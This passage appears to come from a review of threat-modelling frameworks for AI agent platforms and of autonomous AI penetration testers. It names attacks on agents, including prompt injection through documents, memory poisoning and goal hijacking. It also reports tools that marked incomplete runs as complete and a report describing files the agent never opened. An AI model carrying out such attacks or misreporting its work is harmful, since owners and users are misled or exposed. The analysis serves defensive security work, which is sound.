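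The label STRIDE+LM is also ambiguous. *Agentic AI Security* (Novack, 2025) uses the last two letters for "lack of accountability" and "misunderstanding", and seven of 25 threats from two OWASP lists can fall under these categories. Lack of accountability overlaps heavily with repudiation. Misunderstanding adds more to STRIDE because it covers bad judgements caused by missing context as well as by an attack, so the wrong San Jose example fits there. Memory poisoning could be classed as either misunderstanding or tampering. Leath and Huang write "STRIDE-LM" without expanding it. In older security usage, LM stands for lateral movement, in which an intruder moves from one compromised machine to others.

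Narajala and Narayan (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, start from the threats. Their Advanced Threat Framework for Autonomous AI Agents (ATFAA) lists nine and assigns each to STRIDE:

| Threat | STRIDE category |
|---|---|
| T1: Hijacking the agent's reasoning | Tampering |
| T2: Corrupting its goals, at once or gradually | Tampering |
| T3: Poisoning its knowledge or memory | Tampering, information disclosure |
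| T4: Making it take unauthorised actions | Elevation of privilege |
| T5: Using up its computing resources | Denial of service |
| T6: Falsifying the identity of an agent or user | Spoofing |
| T7: Exploiting people's trust in its output | Spoofing |
| T8: Flooding human or automated oversight | Denial of service |
| T9: Obscuring who was responsible | Repudiation |

Most of these assignments are natural, but T7 fits spoofing poorly because the user may be dealing with the real agent and receiving manipulated advice from it. The list also includes repudiation, which the STRIDE studies of MCP and OpenClaw almost left out.

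Narajala and Narayan's entry on memory poisoning describes a loop in which the agent acts on a false belief, logs the result, and later retrieves its own log as evidence. One of their main countermeasures, a cryptographic check on stored memory, can reveal that someone changed a note after the agent wrote it. It does not help when the agent wrote the false note after reading a stranger's email, because the note has not changed since. For that case, the platform has to record where each note came from. Seven researchers and practitioners reviewed the framework, but Narajala and Narayan describe it as mainly theoretical and call for tests against live systems.

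MAESTRO, short for Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome, sorts threats by where they arise. The reviewer divides the system into seven layers and works through a published list of threats for each. Memory poisoning, for example, belongs to layer 2, data operations. The reviewer then looks for attacks that cross layers, rates likelihood and impact, plans mitigations, and keeps monitoring after deployment. Other schemes also divide an agent by location, including a review method with five zones.

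Even with layers, analysts can disagree about where a threat belongs. Bishop Fox places hidden instructions in a vendor's response in layer 7, the agent ecosystem, while Ken Huang's analysis of OpenClaw places those in chat messages in layer 1, the model. Bishop Fox also discusses an agent with too much access to approval data under both layer 6 and layer 4.

The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications lists threats but gives no procedure for analysing a system. Its entries include agent goal hijacking (ASI01) and memory and context poisoning (ASI06). A team can use the list with any of the other methods, so it is the simplest way for a reviewer who knows STRIDE but not agents to learn which threats to look for.

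| Framework | Where memory poisoning goes |
|---|---|
| STRIDE | Tampering, at the memory store |
| ASTRIDE | A, attacks specific to AI agents |
| STRIDE-AI (2026) | Tampering, in the sense of data or model poisoning |
| STRIDE+LM, in Novack's version | Tampering or misunderstanding |
| ATFAA | T3, under tampering and information disclosure |
| MAESTRO | Layer 2, data operations |
| OWASP agentic list | ASI06 |

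Memory poisoning fits into every framework, and the choice of framework makes little difference to the fix. The frameworks differ in whether someone unaware of the threat would learn of it from them. ASTRIDE, ATFAA and the OWASP list explicitly mention the corruption of memory or context. MAESTRO's original list for layer 2 comes close, with data tampering and compromised retrieval pipelines.

None of the lists is complete. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) scores 16 frameworks against 193 threats to agents. OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative scored highest, giving at least moderate guidance on 65.3 per cent of the threats, and ATFAA, together with its set of mitigations, reached 62.2 per cent. OWASP's initiative also had the highest share for direct and specific mitigations, but this was only 14.5 per cent. The percentages depend on how the researchers divided up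 the threats.

A threat model can also avoid most of the work of sorting threats into categories. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) starts with the assets that an attack could harm, then uses attack trees to estimate how likely each harm is in a particular deployment. This resembles Nagaraja and Bahsi's work on the healthcare assistant. Van hamme and colleagues applied the method to a personal agent on OpenClaw and quantified how much network sandboxing and limited permissions reduce risk. Both controls restrict what an attacker can reach after a successful injection, so they help even if nobody has listed every way of injecting text.

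### MAESTRO applied to OpenClaw's code

In *OpenClaw Threat Model*, Ken Huang (2026) applied MAESTRO to OpenClaw's source code in February 2026. He listed 39 threats and rated 11 critical, 12 high, 13 medium and 3 low.

| Layer | Threats | Critical | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | 5 | 2 | Prompt injection through chat messages |
| 2. Data operations | 6 | 3 | Credentials stored without encryption |
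| 3. Agent frameworks | 6 | 2 | Injected text that triggers shell or browser tools |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | 6 | 2 | A gateway open to the network without authentication |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | 5 | 0 | No detection of unusual behaviour at runtime |
| 6. Security and compliance | 6 | 1 | A setting that lets anyone message the agent |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | 5 | 1 | Malicious plug-ins |

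Memory poisoning appears at layer 2, where it targets the store that OpenClaw searches for relevant memories, and is rated high. The suggested mitigations include giving each agent a separate store, checking content before storing it, and regularly auditing stored content.

Nearly every entry names a source file or folder, which makes the list more useful to developers than a generic one. Two entries in layer 5 name none, because they describe things OpenClaw lacked: detection of abnormal behaviour and regular safety evaluations. STRIDE per element could easily miss both, since the diagram does not show what a system lacks.

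Other entries needed no new framework. The six in layer 4, which include forged proxy headers, guessable tokens and outdated dependencies, are all familiar from ordinary server software. Prompt injection appears in both layer 1 and layer 3, so the total of 39 includes some overlap. One entry is titled "Insufficient Logging" but describes logs that contain too many secrets.

The ratings also need careful reading because the list mixes software flaws with unsafe settings that a user would have to choose. For example, Huang rates gateway exposure as critical, but by default OpenClaw's gateway accepted connections only from the same machine. Similarly, the default policy for direct messages required approval of new senders. Huang does not report any attempt to carry out the attacks.

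Huang also traces one attack across layers. An intruder who gets through the gateway reaches the stored sessions, alters the conversation history, and so influences the model, its sub-agents and eventually other agents. The list includes each step separately, but the chain shows that the gateway's authentication also protects the memory. A reviewer who works through one component at a time might miss this.

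### From a diagram or code to a threat model

Because agent platforms change often and manual reviews are slow, developers have built tools that automate STRIDE threat modelling from a picture, a written description or the source code of a platform.

Bandara and colleagues' ASTRIDE platform takes an architecture diagram as input. Three vision-language models each examine the diagram and list threats, giving the affected component, a severity and a mitigation for each. Software agents combine the lists into one prompt for OpenAI's gpt-oss, a reasoning model that resolves the differences and writes the final threat model.

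Bandara and colleagues generated about 1,200 synthetic records, each with a diagram and labelled threats, and used two thirds to train the vision models, one sixth for validation and one sixth for testing. Their results consist of training and validation losses, which measure how far a model's output is from the labelled answers, and examples of output before and after training. In one example, a Llama model named only prompt injection before training, but also named context poisoning and unsafe tool invocation afterwards.

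Bandara and colleagues do not report what share of the threats in the test records the models detected, or how many of the reported threats were wrong. The validation loss was consistently higher than the training loss, at times by a factor of three, which they acknowledge is a sign of overfitting. The examples show that the models learned the vocabulary of agent threats, but do not support the conclusion that ASTRIDE significantly improves accuracy. Merging three lists also offers limited protection against missed threats, since models trained on the same synthetic diagrams probably miss similar ones.

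STRIDE GPT, an open-source tool, can produce a threat model in one pass from a written description or analyse a codebase in several stages. In the staged analysis, a planner first surveys the folders and divides the code into subsystems. An agent then explores each subsystem with tools for reading and searching files, and can load reference cards on threats to language models and agents, including the OWASP agentic list. The agent must quote the relevant code for every threat, and the tool compares the quotation with the file. A final stage looks for threats that span subsystems and draws a data flow diagram. STRIDE GPT can also turn threats into test cases. Some autonomous penetration testers start from a threat model.

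The check on quotations prevents the agent from inventing code, but it cannot establish that the quoted code is vulnerable. Incomplete coverage is harder to spot. The release notes for version 0.20 describe an earlier fault in which the planner received an alphabetical sample of files, so one large folder could crowd out the rest. On crAPI, an OWASP test application, the plan left out two of six services, yet the tool reported the run as complete. A subsystem whose analysis had crashed also looked the same as one in which the agent had found no threats. Version 0.20 samples every folder and records why each analysis stopped.

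The same release fixed a security weakness in STRIDE GPT. The agent's file tools could read the hidden folder that stores a project's version history, where build systems sometimes leave an access token. STRIDE GPT is an agent that reads other people's text while it has access to private files, so it needs the same scrutiny as the systems it examines.

TITO (Threat In and Threat Out) runs whenever a developer proposes a change to the code. According to Leath and Huang, who present the tool as their own, it looks for signs of an agent, such as a set of tools, a memory system or calls to a language model. It then maps the data flows, classifies threats by STRIDE-LM and MAESTRO layer, and connects them into possible attack paths. TITO posts the results as a comment on the proposed change, and a team can have it block any change that introduces a critical threat.

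Developers can restrict the report to threats that the change adds or alters. This is a sensible way to keep threat models up to date, at least for code changes. It would not catch a new tool that a user connects to a running agent. TITO also examines only layers 1 to 3, because code alone reveals little about deployment, monitoring or other agents.

In Leath and Huang's demonstration, TITO took about three seconds to scan an assistant that could run shell commands, handle files, browse the web, query a database and send notifications. It found 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats. The most useful result was a path from a user's message through the model to the tools with no permission check.

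The critical finding that Leath and Huang present first is less convincing. TITO flagged the OpenAI API key being copied from the configuration into the headers of a request to an outside service. Applications normally authenticate to hosted models this way, so the description does not show a flaw, and a strict setting could block a harmless change because of this finding. Leath and Huang do not report how often TITO raises false alarms or misses real threats.

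### How good machine-written threat models are

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested their STRIDE-AI method on a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails. The chatbot was built on Llama-3-8b, a small model. They wrote 50 adversarial prompts, ten in each of five categories, and ran each three times. The attacks succeeded 80 per cent of the time at first, and 15 per cent after the researchers cleaned up retrieved documents and marked them as separate from instructions.

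This result is better evidence about the two defences than about the threat model that led to them, because nobody reviewed the same chatbot with ordinary STRIDE. The test also judged success by what the chatbot wrote rather than by any action it took, so it did not cover the main danger of an agent. Some of the reported rates, such as 85 per cent, are presumably rounded, because they do not correspond to a whole number of the 30 responses in each category.

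A better test is to give a tool a system whose flaws are already known. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026), Adamov, Fucci and colleagues compared their own tool, ThreMoLIA, with Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool on two deliberately vulnerable applications. ThreMoLIA used GPT-5 and drew on STRIDE and several lists of AI threats, while Microsoft's tool applies STRIDE to a diagram without a language model. Both tools received diagrams and descriptions of the applications but not the lists of flaws. An expert then counted a flaw as covered if at least one threat in a tool's output described it or the condition that made it exploitable.

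| Known flaws | ThreMoLIA, best configuration | Microsoft's tool |
|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat, a cloud application (7) | 7 | 4 |
| VulnBank, a banking application (63) | 58 | 35 |
| Both (70) | 65 | 39 |

ThreMoLIA's best configurations covered all ten flaws in the bank's AI customer support, while Microsoft's tool covered none. This supports the view that STRIDE needs a source of agent-specific threats, although the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the threat lists and how much from the language model. ThreMoLIA also covered 48 of the bank's 53 conventional flaws, compared with 35 for Microsoft's tool.

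The score of 58 combines two runs with extra documentation. With only the diagram, ThreMoLIA covered 46 of the bank's flaws, still more than Microsoft's tool. The study's larger weakness is that it did not penalise irrelevant threats, so a tool that listed every common flaw for every component would have scored very well but been of little use to a developer.

*Beyond the Mandate* (2026) applies a similar test to the Agent Payments Protocol, a standard for purchases by AI agents. It compares five runs of STRIDE GPT with a catalogue of 48 threats that the researchers had derived with MAESTRO. Together, the runs covered 32 of the 48 at least partly. The result is not a neutral measure of STRIDE, because a language model did the matching and the catalogue came from a rival framework. Still, a team that relied on STRIDE GPT alone would have missed many of the threats the researchers found. The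 researchers had also wanted to include ASTRIDE and STRIDE-AI, but found no public material with which to reproduce either analysis.

Comparisons with human experts are less favourable than the test on known flaws. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 56 threat models from six tools, for two applications that use biometric authentication. It compared them with four baselines representing novice and expert work. The machine-written threats somewhat resembled the human ones, but the tools performed poorly overall, especially on the threats that experts had found. How the tools prompted their models mattered about as much as the models' reasoning ability.

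*Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* reaches a similar conclusion from 24 system descriptions and 745 known threats. Three models, o1, o3 and Sonnet, quickly produced structured threat models and suggested some plausible threats missing from the reference data, but their output lacked the depth and reliability of expert work. These models are now well behind the best available, so the gap has probably changed. We can't tell from either comparison how current models would do on an agent platform.

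Small models are still a poor choice for threat modelling. In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) tested eight relatively small open models, in 52 configurations, on classifying six threats to 5G mobile networks by STRIDE category. Larger models generally did better, but none was reliable enough, and extra training on telecommunications or security texts did not consistently help. Six threats are too few to compare the models closely, but the models fell short even though they only had to label given threats, which should be easier than discovering them.

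The software company GitLab has made an AI agent its primary way to create threat models, and its instructions reflect similar limits. GitLab's *Threat Modeling HowTo* tells employees to select at least Claude Opus 5, because smaller models cover noticeably fewer threats. The agent interviews the author about a new feature, draws a data flow diagram and proposes threats, and the author has to confirm each one. The feature's team then checks the diagram against the real system, removes false positives and adds what the agent missed. The security team begins its review only after these steps.

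The order of these checks matters because a weak threat model can look finished. Shostack + Friends Blog criticises one that a language model wrote from a published prompt, calling it "exactly credible enough to convince a non-expert". GitLab's procedure brings in people who know how the feature works before the security team sees a polished document, because they are most likely to notice a missing component or a wrongly drawn trust boundary.

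## How an autonomous penetration tester works

An autonomous penetration tester is an AI agent system that plans, runs and checks a penetration test without step-by-step human direction. It is itself a kind of agent platform, and its tools may include a command shell, a browser and security scanners.

Early systems such as PentestGPT only suggested the next step, and a person ran the command and reported the result. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong et al., 2026) traces the later changes through 81 papers. Developers first connected the model to tools, then divided the work among several agents, and most recently trained models by reinforcement learning, rewarding successes that a program can verify.

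A conventional script can contain a language model, so having one does not make a tester autonomous. *Agentic Security* (Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a tester called Inspectra, proposes measuring autonomy by how much of the variation in a system's actions its observations explain. The score is 0 for a program that always runs the same three scanners in the same order, however sophisticated its model, and 1 for a system whose every step follows from what it has seen.

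### Target, scope and credentials

A test needs permission and limits before it starts. AWS Security Agent, a commercial tester from Amazon's cloud business, became generally available in March 2026 and is now part of a larger product, AWS Continuum. Customers must prove that they own the target domain by adding a record to its settings or uploading a file. According to AWS's *Create a penetration test*, they can then limit the scope by excluding types of flaw and particular paths, such as a page that deletes records. They can also name outside services that the agent may visit but not test, such as a sign-in provider.

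Credentials matter because much of an application usually lies behind its login page. If the customer supplies an account for each role, the agent can check whether an ordinary user can reach an administrator's functions. Noumi and colleagues write that when sign-in fails, a conventional scanner can finish normally but leave everything behind the login out of its results. They also warn that a second sign-in factor defeats automated login, whereas AWS lists multi-factor sign-in among the methods its agent can handle.

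Customers may give the agent source code, design documents and existing threat models. In an example from AWS, an administrative page displays the database password. The code works as designed, so there is no bug for a scanner that only reads code to flag. According to the requirements document, the designers were relying on a separate sign-in gateway to keep outsiders away, which is an assumption the agent can test.

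### The planner and its workers

*Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (David and Gervais, 2025) describes in unusual detail how a tester works internally. Its open-source system, MAPTA, tests web applications and has three roles, which all ran on GPT-5.

| Role | Work | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Plans the test, assigns tasks and writes the report | Eight, including delegation, shell commands, Python, test email accounts and alerts |
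| Sandbox agents | Carry out narrow tasks | Shell commands and Python |
| Validation agent | Runs a proposed proof and returns pass or fail, with evidence | Execution in the job's container |

Suppose the target is an expenses application. The coordinator first lists likely weak points in order of priority, each with a precondition. For example, an employee might be able to open a colleague's receipts, which the coordinator can test only after signing in. The coordinator then runs the checks itself or hands them to sandbox agents, and uses the results to determine which preconditions hold. If a weakness looks real, the coordinator builds a minimal proof of concept and states what should happen if the flaw exists, such as a second test account's receipt appearing. The validation agent runs the proof and looks for that effect. The job ends after a successful validation or at a limit on time,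 tool calls or cost.

All the agents in a job share one container, but each has its own context window. A sandbox agent can therefore use a file or login session that another agent left there without reading the long record of how that agent obtained it. When the job ends, MAPTA removes the container, deletes the credentials, and keeps only the evidence and minimal logs.

David and Gervais used all three roles on ten open-source applications whose code MAPTA could read. The coordinator processed an average of 620,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per application, and the sandbox agents processed between 413,000 and 7.3 million. Most of the reading usually happened outside the coordinator's context, which is the main purpose of delegation.

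The coordinator ran alone in MAPTA's benchmark, so the benchmark score is not evidence for this division of work. David and Gervais considered one agent sufficient for the benchmark's small applications, and they did not repeat the ten larger assessments with a single agent for comparison.

*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that separate roles mostly compensate for older models' difficulty in following long instructions. The researchers ran five systems on the same 104 web challenges. The best system led the worst by 12 percentage points with GPT-4o and by 9 with GPT-5. Relative to the weakest system's score, the gap halved, which the paper calls convergence. In percentage points, it shrank by only a quarter, so system design still mattered with the newer model.

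### Specialised agents

MAPTA's sandbox agents are generalists, whereas AWE (Jaswal and Baghel, 2026) has a separate agent for each of several classes of web flaw, such as database injection or access to another user's records. Each agent follows a procedure that its developers wrote in code. It first observes how the application handles harmless input, and then the language model proposes a test that fits those observations. Another model call uses the results of the initial survey to choose which agents to run, so AWE does not try every agent on every page.

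This arrangement helps keep the model on task, but AWE can only look for flaws its developers anticipated. AWE solved more injection challenges than MAPTA but fewer challenges overall. The two systems used different models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of specialisation.

PenForge (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) creates its expert agents during the test. A planner surveys the application, looks up background knowledge and ranks the likely types of attack. For the highest-ranked type, it has a language model write the instructions for a new expert, including details of the target, advice on method and operating limits. The expert can take up to 30 steps. If it fails, the planner consults a log of what the expert tried, revises the ranking and creates another expert.

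PenForge can adapt its experts to an unfamiliar application, but nobody has checked an expert's instructions before it starts work. PenForge failed mainly by choosing the wrong tool or using the wrong settings, which a fixed procedure like AWE's might prevent. It also stops at its first success, which suits a benchmark with one known flaw per application, but the owner of a real system wants to know about any other flaws.

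The design AWS described in February 2026 combines the two approaches. Worker agents first carry out a fixed set of tasks for each major risk category. A planner then uses their findings to write further tasks specific to the application.

MAPTA, AWE and PenForge do not look for prompt injection. On an agent platform, they could test the gateway's web interface but would not systematically test whether a hostile document can control the model. Noumi and colleagues treat attacks on a product's language model as a separate kind of testing, and Inspectra has a separate component for them.

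### The record of the target

A tester has to record which pages exist, which accounts work and what it has already tried. The context window is a poor place for this record. In one early Inspectra run, the final report contradicted evidence from three phases earlier and described files that the agent had never opened. The earlier evidence had dropped out of the context, and the model could not detect that it was missing.

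Noumi and colleagues estimate how soon this happens. In their example, fixed instructions take up 12,000 tokens of a 200,000-token window, and each phase of the test adds 28,000. The remaining 188,000 tokens are enough for fewer than seven phases. If each phase instead stores its evidence elsewhere and passes on a 1,500-token summary, the same space holds 125 summaries. Doubling the window without summarising would only about double the number of phases.

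Deng and colleagues found the same problem in other systems. In 18 per cent of the 200 failed runs they examined, the agent had lost track of an earlier discovery, such as a password, by the time it needed it. Their tester, PentestGPT v2, keeps a structured record outside the context window. It also estimates how difficult each line of attack will be and abandons those that look too difficult. The estimate is based on the number of steps left, the strength of the evidence, the space left in the context window and past success.

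AWE keeps a short-term memory of the inputs it has tried on the current target and their results, so that it does not repeat them. Its long-term memory carries lessons about defences and successful approaches from one target to the next. An operator who tests systems for several clients would have to make sure these lessons do not reveal one client's weaknesses to another.

### A mediator around the model

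An instruction such as "test only this host" affects what the model proposes but cannot stop a forbidden action from running. Noumi and colleagues write that the instruction may fail because the model's output varies between runs, the context fills up, or text on the target leads the model to do something else. The last is indirect prompt injection. A penetration tester is particularly exposed to it because its work is largely reading untrusted material.

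Inspectra places a deterministic mediator, written in ordinary code, between the model and its tools. For each proposed call, the mediator logs the request, rejects it if the target is out of scope, checks the remaining budget, cleans the arguments and runs the tool with a time limit. It then logs the result and returns it to the model marked as data. The mediator applies the same scope check regardless of which agent made the request or why, so an agent that an attacker controls still cannot run a call outside the scope.

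That guarantee depends on whether the mediator can determine what a call will reach. This is easy for a scanner that takes a single address, but much harder for general shell and Python tools like MAPTA's, because a script can contact addresses not declared in the request. Inspectra's mediator rejects arguments that contain a second target, but a tester with general tools also needs network restrictions on its container.

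The mediator enforces time limits as well. One scan that normally took less than an hour lasted six because a tool kept investigating a single parameter. For tools that usually finish quickly but occasionally run for a very long time, Noumi and colleagues derive the best limit:

Time limit = α × v / c

Here *v* is the value of a completed run, *c* is the cost per minute, and a lower α means that very long runs are more common. Running times are assumed to follow a Pareto distribution, so the longer a tool has run, the less likely it is to finish in the next minute. After *t* minutes, that chance is roughly α/*t*, and waiting is worthwhile only while the chance multiplied by *v* exceeds *c*. If α is 0.75, a completed run is worth $40 and each minute costs $1, the time limit is 30 minutes.

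A limit on each call does not control the total, so Inspectra also limits tool time for the whole session and the number of turns the planner may take. AWS charges $50 for each hour of agent work and estimated in March that an average test takes 24 hours and costs $1,200. In August, AWS (2026) added the first built-in way for customers to cap that total.

### Validation and base rates

A language model can convincingly describe a flaw that does not exist. For instance, a database query may look unsafe in the code even though a check elsewhere makes it harmless. Validation by execution requires the system to produce the predicted effect, such as showing a record the test account should not be able to see.

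This step is important because real flaws are rare. Suppose an application has 2,000 places where a certain flaw could occur, and 20 of them contain it. A detector catches 90 per cent of the real flaws and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the harmless places. The validator then tries to exploit everything the detector flagged.

| Stage | Real flaws | Harmless places |
|---|---|---|
| In the application | 20 | 1,980 |
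| Flagged by the detector | 18 | 99 |
| Confirmed by execution | 15 | 1 |

Before validation, only 18 of the 117 reports are correct, or 15 per cent. Afterwards, 15 of 16 are correct, or 94 per cent. The cost is that the system now misses five real flaws instead of two, because the validator could not reproduce three of them. In general, the share of reports that are correct is:

Precision = *p* × *s* / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

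where *p* is the proportion of places with a real flaw, *s* is the share of real flaws that the detector catches, and *f* is the share of harmless places that it flags. When *p* is small, even a low *f* produces most of the reports.

False alarms can also outnumber real findings in large code reviews. Codex Security, OpenAI's tool for finding flaws in source code, scanned more than 1.2 million commits (recorded changes to code) in 30 days and reported 792 critical findings, according to OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview*. If it had also raised a false critical alarm on just 1 per cent of the commits, it would have produced about 12,000 false alarms.

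Noumi and colleagues calculate how reliable a positive verdict is when software judges whether an attack on a language model has succeeded. In their example, 5 per cent of attacks succeed, and the first judge detects 90 per cent of the successes but also flags 30 per cent of the failures. Only 14 per cent of its positive verdicts are therefore correct. A second judge reviews those verdicts and confirms 85 per cent of the correct ones and 10 per cent of the false ones, which raises the share that are correct to 57 per cent.

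That improvement requires the two judges to make different mistakes. If both are the same model with different prompts, they will tend to fail on the same cases, and the second adds little. Execution is a better second check because the running application's behaviour does not depend on how persuasive the model's explanation was. Inspectra still used a simple heuristic as its second judge, so it had not yet gained the improvement its developers calculated.

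Executing an attack does not always show whether a flaw is real. David and Gervais acknowledge that MAPTA's validation agent may reject a real flaw that appears only under other conditions. It may also confirm a false one, particularly when the answer depends on what the application should allow. For example, a transaction that skips an approval step could be a flaw or an intended exception. AWS uses both fixed checks and validating agents, which apply security experts' written criteria for what a real attack must demonstrate.

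Some attempts produce no usable answer, perhaps because the tool timed out or the model's provider blocked the response. Noumi and colleagues found that testing software often records these attempts as failed attacks. They expect blocked and incomplete responses to come disproportionately from attacks that were working, so counting them as failures would make the target look safer than it is. Their remedy is a third verdict for attempts that can't be scored.

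### The report

A typical finding in an AWS report includes a severity score, the evidence, the steps to reproduce the problem and its likely effect on the business. The service can also propose a code change for developers to review, and since August it has been able to recheck a finding after the fix.

Noumi and colleagues want the report to show what the tester did not finish, and they recommend reserving 5 to 10 per cent of the session's budget for writing it. Inspectra labels any class of flaw whose tests ran out of time. Ordinary code also checks that each agent has delivered its results, because an agent can end normally without writing its output file. The next stage would then skip an entire class of flaw, as though the agent had found nothing.

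Repeated tests of the same system can give different results. Two Inspectra customers noticed that the number of findings changed although their code had not. Inspectra now merges duplicate findings and assigns severity mainly from a fixed table. This makes the reports more consistent but does not find flaws that a run missed. AWS suggests running the test several times and combining the findings, which can find these flaws but costs more.

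### Testing with the source code

Source code reveals rarely used functions and also helps the agent plan. AWS's tester uses a network scanner in black-box tests. When it has the code, it adds a second scanner that writes a description of the application for the later agents.

Older source-code scanners mainly search for known patterns. OpenAI's *Codex Security* instead describes a model that reads the code, reasons about what it does and uses tools to investigate. It does not rely on signatures or on fuzzing (feeding a program large amounts of unusual input). A model can relate a function to its purpose and to checks in distant files, so it may recognise an authorisation error that matches no known pattern.

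The main difficulty is the amount of text. The applications in MAPTA's source-based tests had between 51,000 and 1.3 million lines of code, and the larger ones would not fit in a context window. A tester can read such a repository in batches and carry a summary forward, but each summary loses some detail. Noumi and colleagues calculate that if every summary keeps 85 per cent of the important facts, about half of those from the first batch are lost by the fifth. They recommend storing essential facts separately and rereading them in full.

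Source code is also untrusted input, because a comment in a file can contain instructions for the agent that reads it. MAPTA installs each application in an isolated environment to check suspected flaws on a running copy.

### Testing from a threat model

Some systems write a threat model before they look for flaws. One is OpenAI's Aardvark, which was in private testing in 2025 and became Codex Security in March 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*, the agent first analyses the whole repository to produce the threat model. It uses the threat model to search for vulnerabilities and rank them, then tries to reproduce each one in a clean container. Finally, it proposes a fix, which a person reviews.

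OpenAI uses the term "threat model" more loosely than STRIDE practitioners do. Its version is a document that gives an overview of the project and describes its entry points, trust boundaries, authentication assumptions and risky components, which makes it close to a written data flow diagram. The agent can use it to decide where to look, but the document does not have to list what could go wrong at each point.

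Users can edit the document, and OpenAI's *Improving the threat model* advises them to do this first if the findings miss areas they care about. Codex Security can also refine the threat model for later scans when a user changes the severity of a finding. OpenAI reports that false positives fell by more than half during the private test, but doesn't give the original rate or say how much of the drop came from better threat models.

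AWS's automatic threat modelling, introduced as a preview in June 2026, is closer to a conventional STRIDE review. It takes design documents, source code or both, and produces a description of the system and a list of threats by STRIDE category, with each threat linked to evidence in the code. A customer can give the penetration tester an existing threat model to direct it towards the areas of highest risk. A related AWS service for code vulnerabilities generates threat models from the code, uses agents called hunters to look for flaws, removes duplicates, and tries to exploit the remaining candidates in a sandbox.

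Starting from a threat model should help a tester focus a limited budget on the parts of a system that matter most, although neither company's announcement compares results with and without one. The tester can also miss threats that the model omits. In Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues' comparison, the STRIDE-based analysis missed prompt injection, so a tester that took its priorities from that analysis might never have tried it. Running a fixed set of checks, as AWS's penetration test does in its first phase, offers some protection if the checks cover the missing threat.

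## How reliable and how well contained autonomous testers are

Autonomous testers often manage the individual steps of a penetration test but fail to complete the whole attack. Researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, reviewed 111 experimental studies from 2025 and 2026 to find out what an agent needs to complete every stage. They found that agents often lose track of credentials, open sessions and network routes between stages, according to *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026). For example, an agent might find a working password and then record it under the wrong machine.

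Agents in these studies also worked from outdated information, accepted plausible output as proof that an action had worked, and passed their errors on to other agents. The reviewers attribute most failures in lateral movement between machines to outdated information about the network.

### From single steps to a whole attack

The review cites an end-to-end success rate of 31 per cent from *PentestEval* by Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), who built 12 vulnerable web scenarios and tested nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. PentestGPT achieved that rate after the researchers automated the running of its commands, and 39 per cent when a person ran them. PentestAgent and VulnBot, which were designed to be fully autonomous, achieved only 3 and 6 per cent respectively.

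The models tested in PentestEval were weak at individual steps as well as whole attacks, averaging only about 0.25 for choosing the next attack and for writing the exploit. PentestEval is therefore not a clear example of agents that are good at steps but poor at whole attacks.

*RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) presents 1,148 practice networks built from real vulnerabilities. In each network, the attacker has to break into an entry machine and then two more machines behind it. The researchers kept only networks in which an agent supplied with working exploits had completed the whole path, so every attack was possible. Between 24.5 and 47 per cent of test runs that got into the entry machine still failed to complete the path.

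A fairly low failure rate at each step is enough to produce this result. If every further machine is equally hard and the steps are independent, the chance of finishing is:

Chance of finishing = *q*ⁿ

Here *q* is the chance of success at each further machine and *n* is the number of further machines. The measured rates correspond to a *q* between 73 and 87 per cent. With five further machines instead of two, about 20 to 50 per cent of the runs that got in would finish.

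At least one research system, Incalmo, has done much better in the laboratory. Markovic reports that it reached its targets in 37 of 40 multi-machine environments, while the strongest baseline reached them in three. Rahul Dev T Y and Nath (2026) write in *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* that Incalmo separates planning from its model of the environment and its graph of possible attacks. That design fits the reviewers' diagnosis, since the agent does not have to reconstruct the network from its own conversation.

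Not everyone agrees that lost information is the main obstacle. *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, September 2026) compares two versions of PentestGPT on three public practice machines. The older version ran on Kimi K2.5 and had a person type its commands, while the newer one ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked alone. The newer version broke into all three machines. The older one never finished two of them, although it completed about half of their subtasks.

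The researchers then gave both versions a written record of everything the agent had already examined. The record improved neither version's results and nearly tripled the older version's reasoning time per cycle. In the stalled runs they could review, the older version still had the evidence it needed but never turned it into a specific plan of attack. Lovelace and colleagues conclude that planning may limit the agent more than memory does.

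The two diagnoses conflict less than they appear to. A single practice machine has few credentials and routes for a tester to confuse, whereas the reviewers were describing attacks that cross several machines. Keeping a record of past findings also doesn't correct any that are out of date. Deng and colleagues traced 18 per cent of failed runs to a forgotten discovery, so forgetting is a real problem, but most failures had other causes.

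The tester in *APT-Agent* (2026) succeeded in 59 of 70 runs against seven services. In two of the 11 failures, it opened a remote session on the target but could not connect to that session.

### Results from run to run

A tester can succeed against a target once and fail on the next attempt. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, measured this in May with 400 runs, 100 for each of four older or smaller models. The models attacked identical copies of a server with three vulnerable services. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite succeeded fully in 85 runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 61, GPT-4o-mini in 56 and a small Qwen model in 25. The software around the models listed the phases of the attack and prompted any model that got stuck, so the models had some help in achieving these rates.

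The models also failed for different reasons. Qwen marked the job finished too early in 52 runs, and GPT-4o-mini reached the limit of 25 steps in 23. Claude's 39 unsuccessful runs coincided with an outage at its provider, though an earlier draft of the paper wrongly attributed them to refusals by the model. Someone choosing a model should not count these runs as failed attacks, but for the target's owner they are still incomplete tests.

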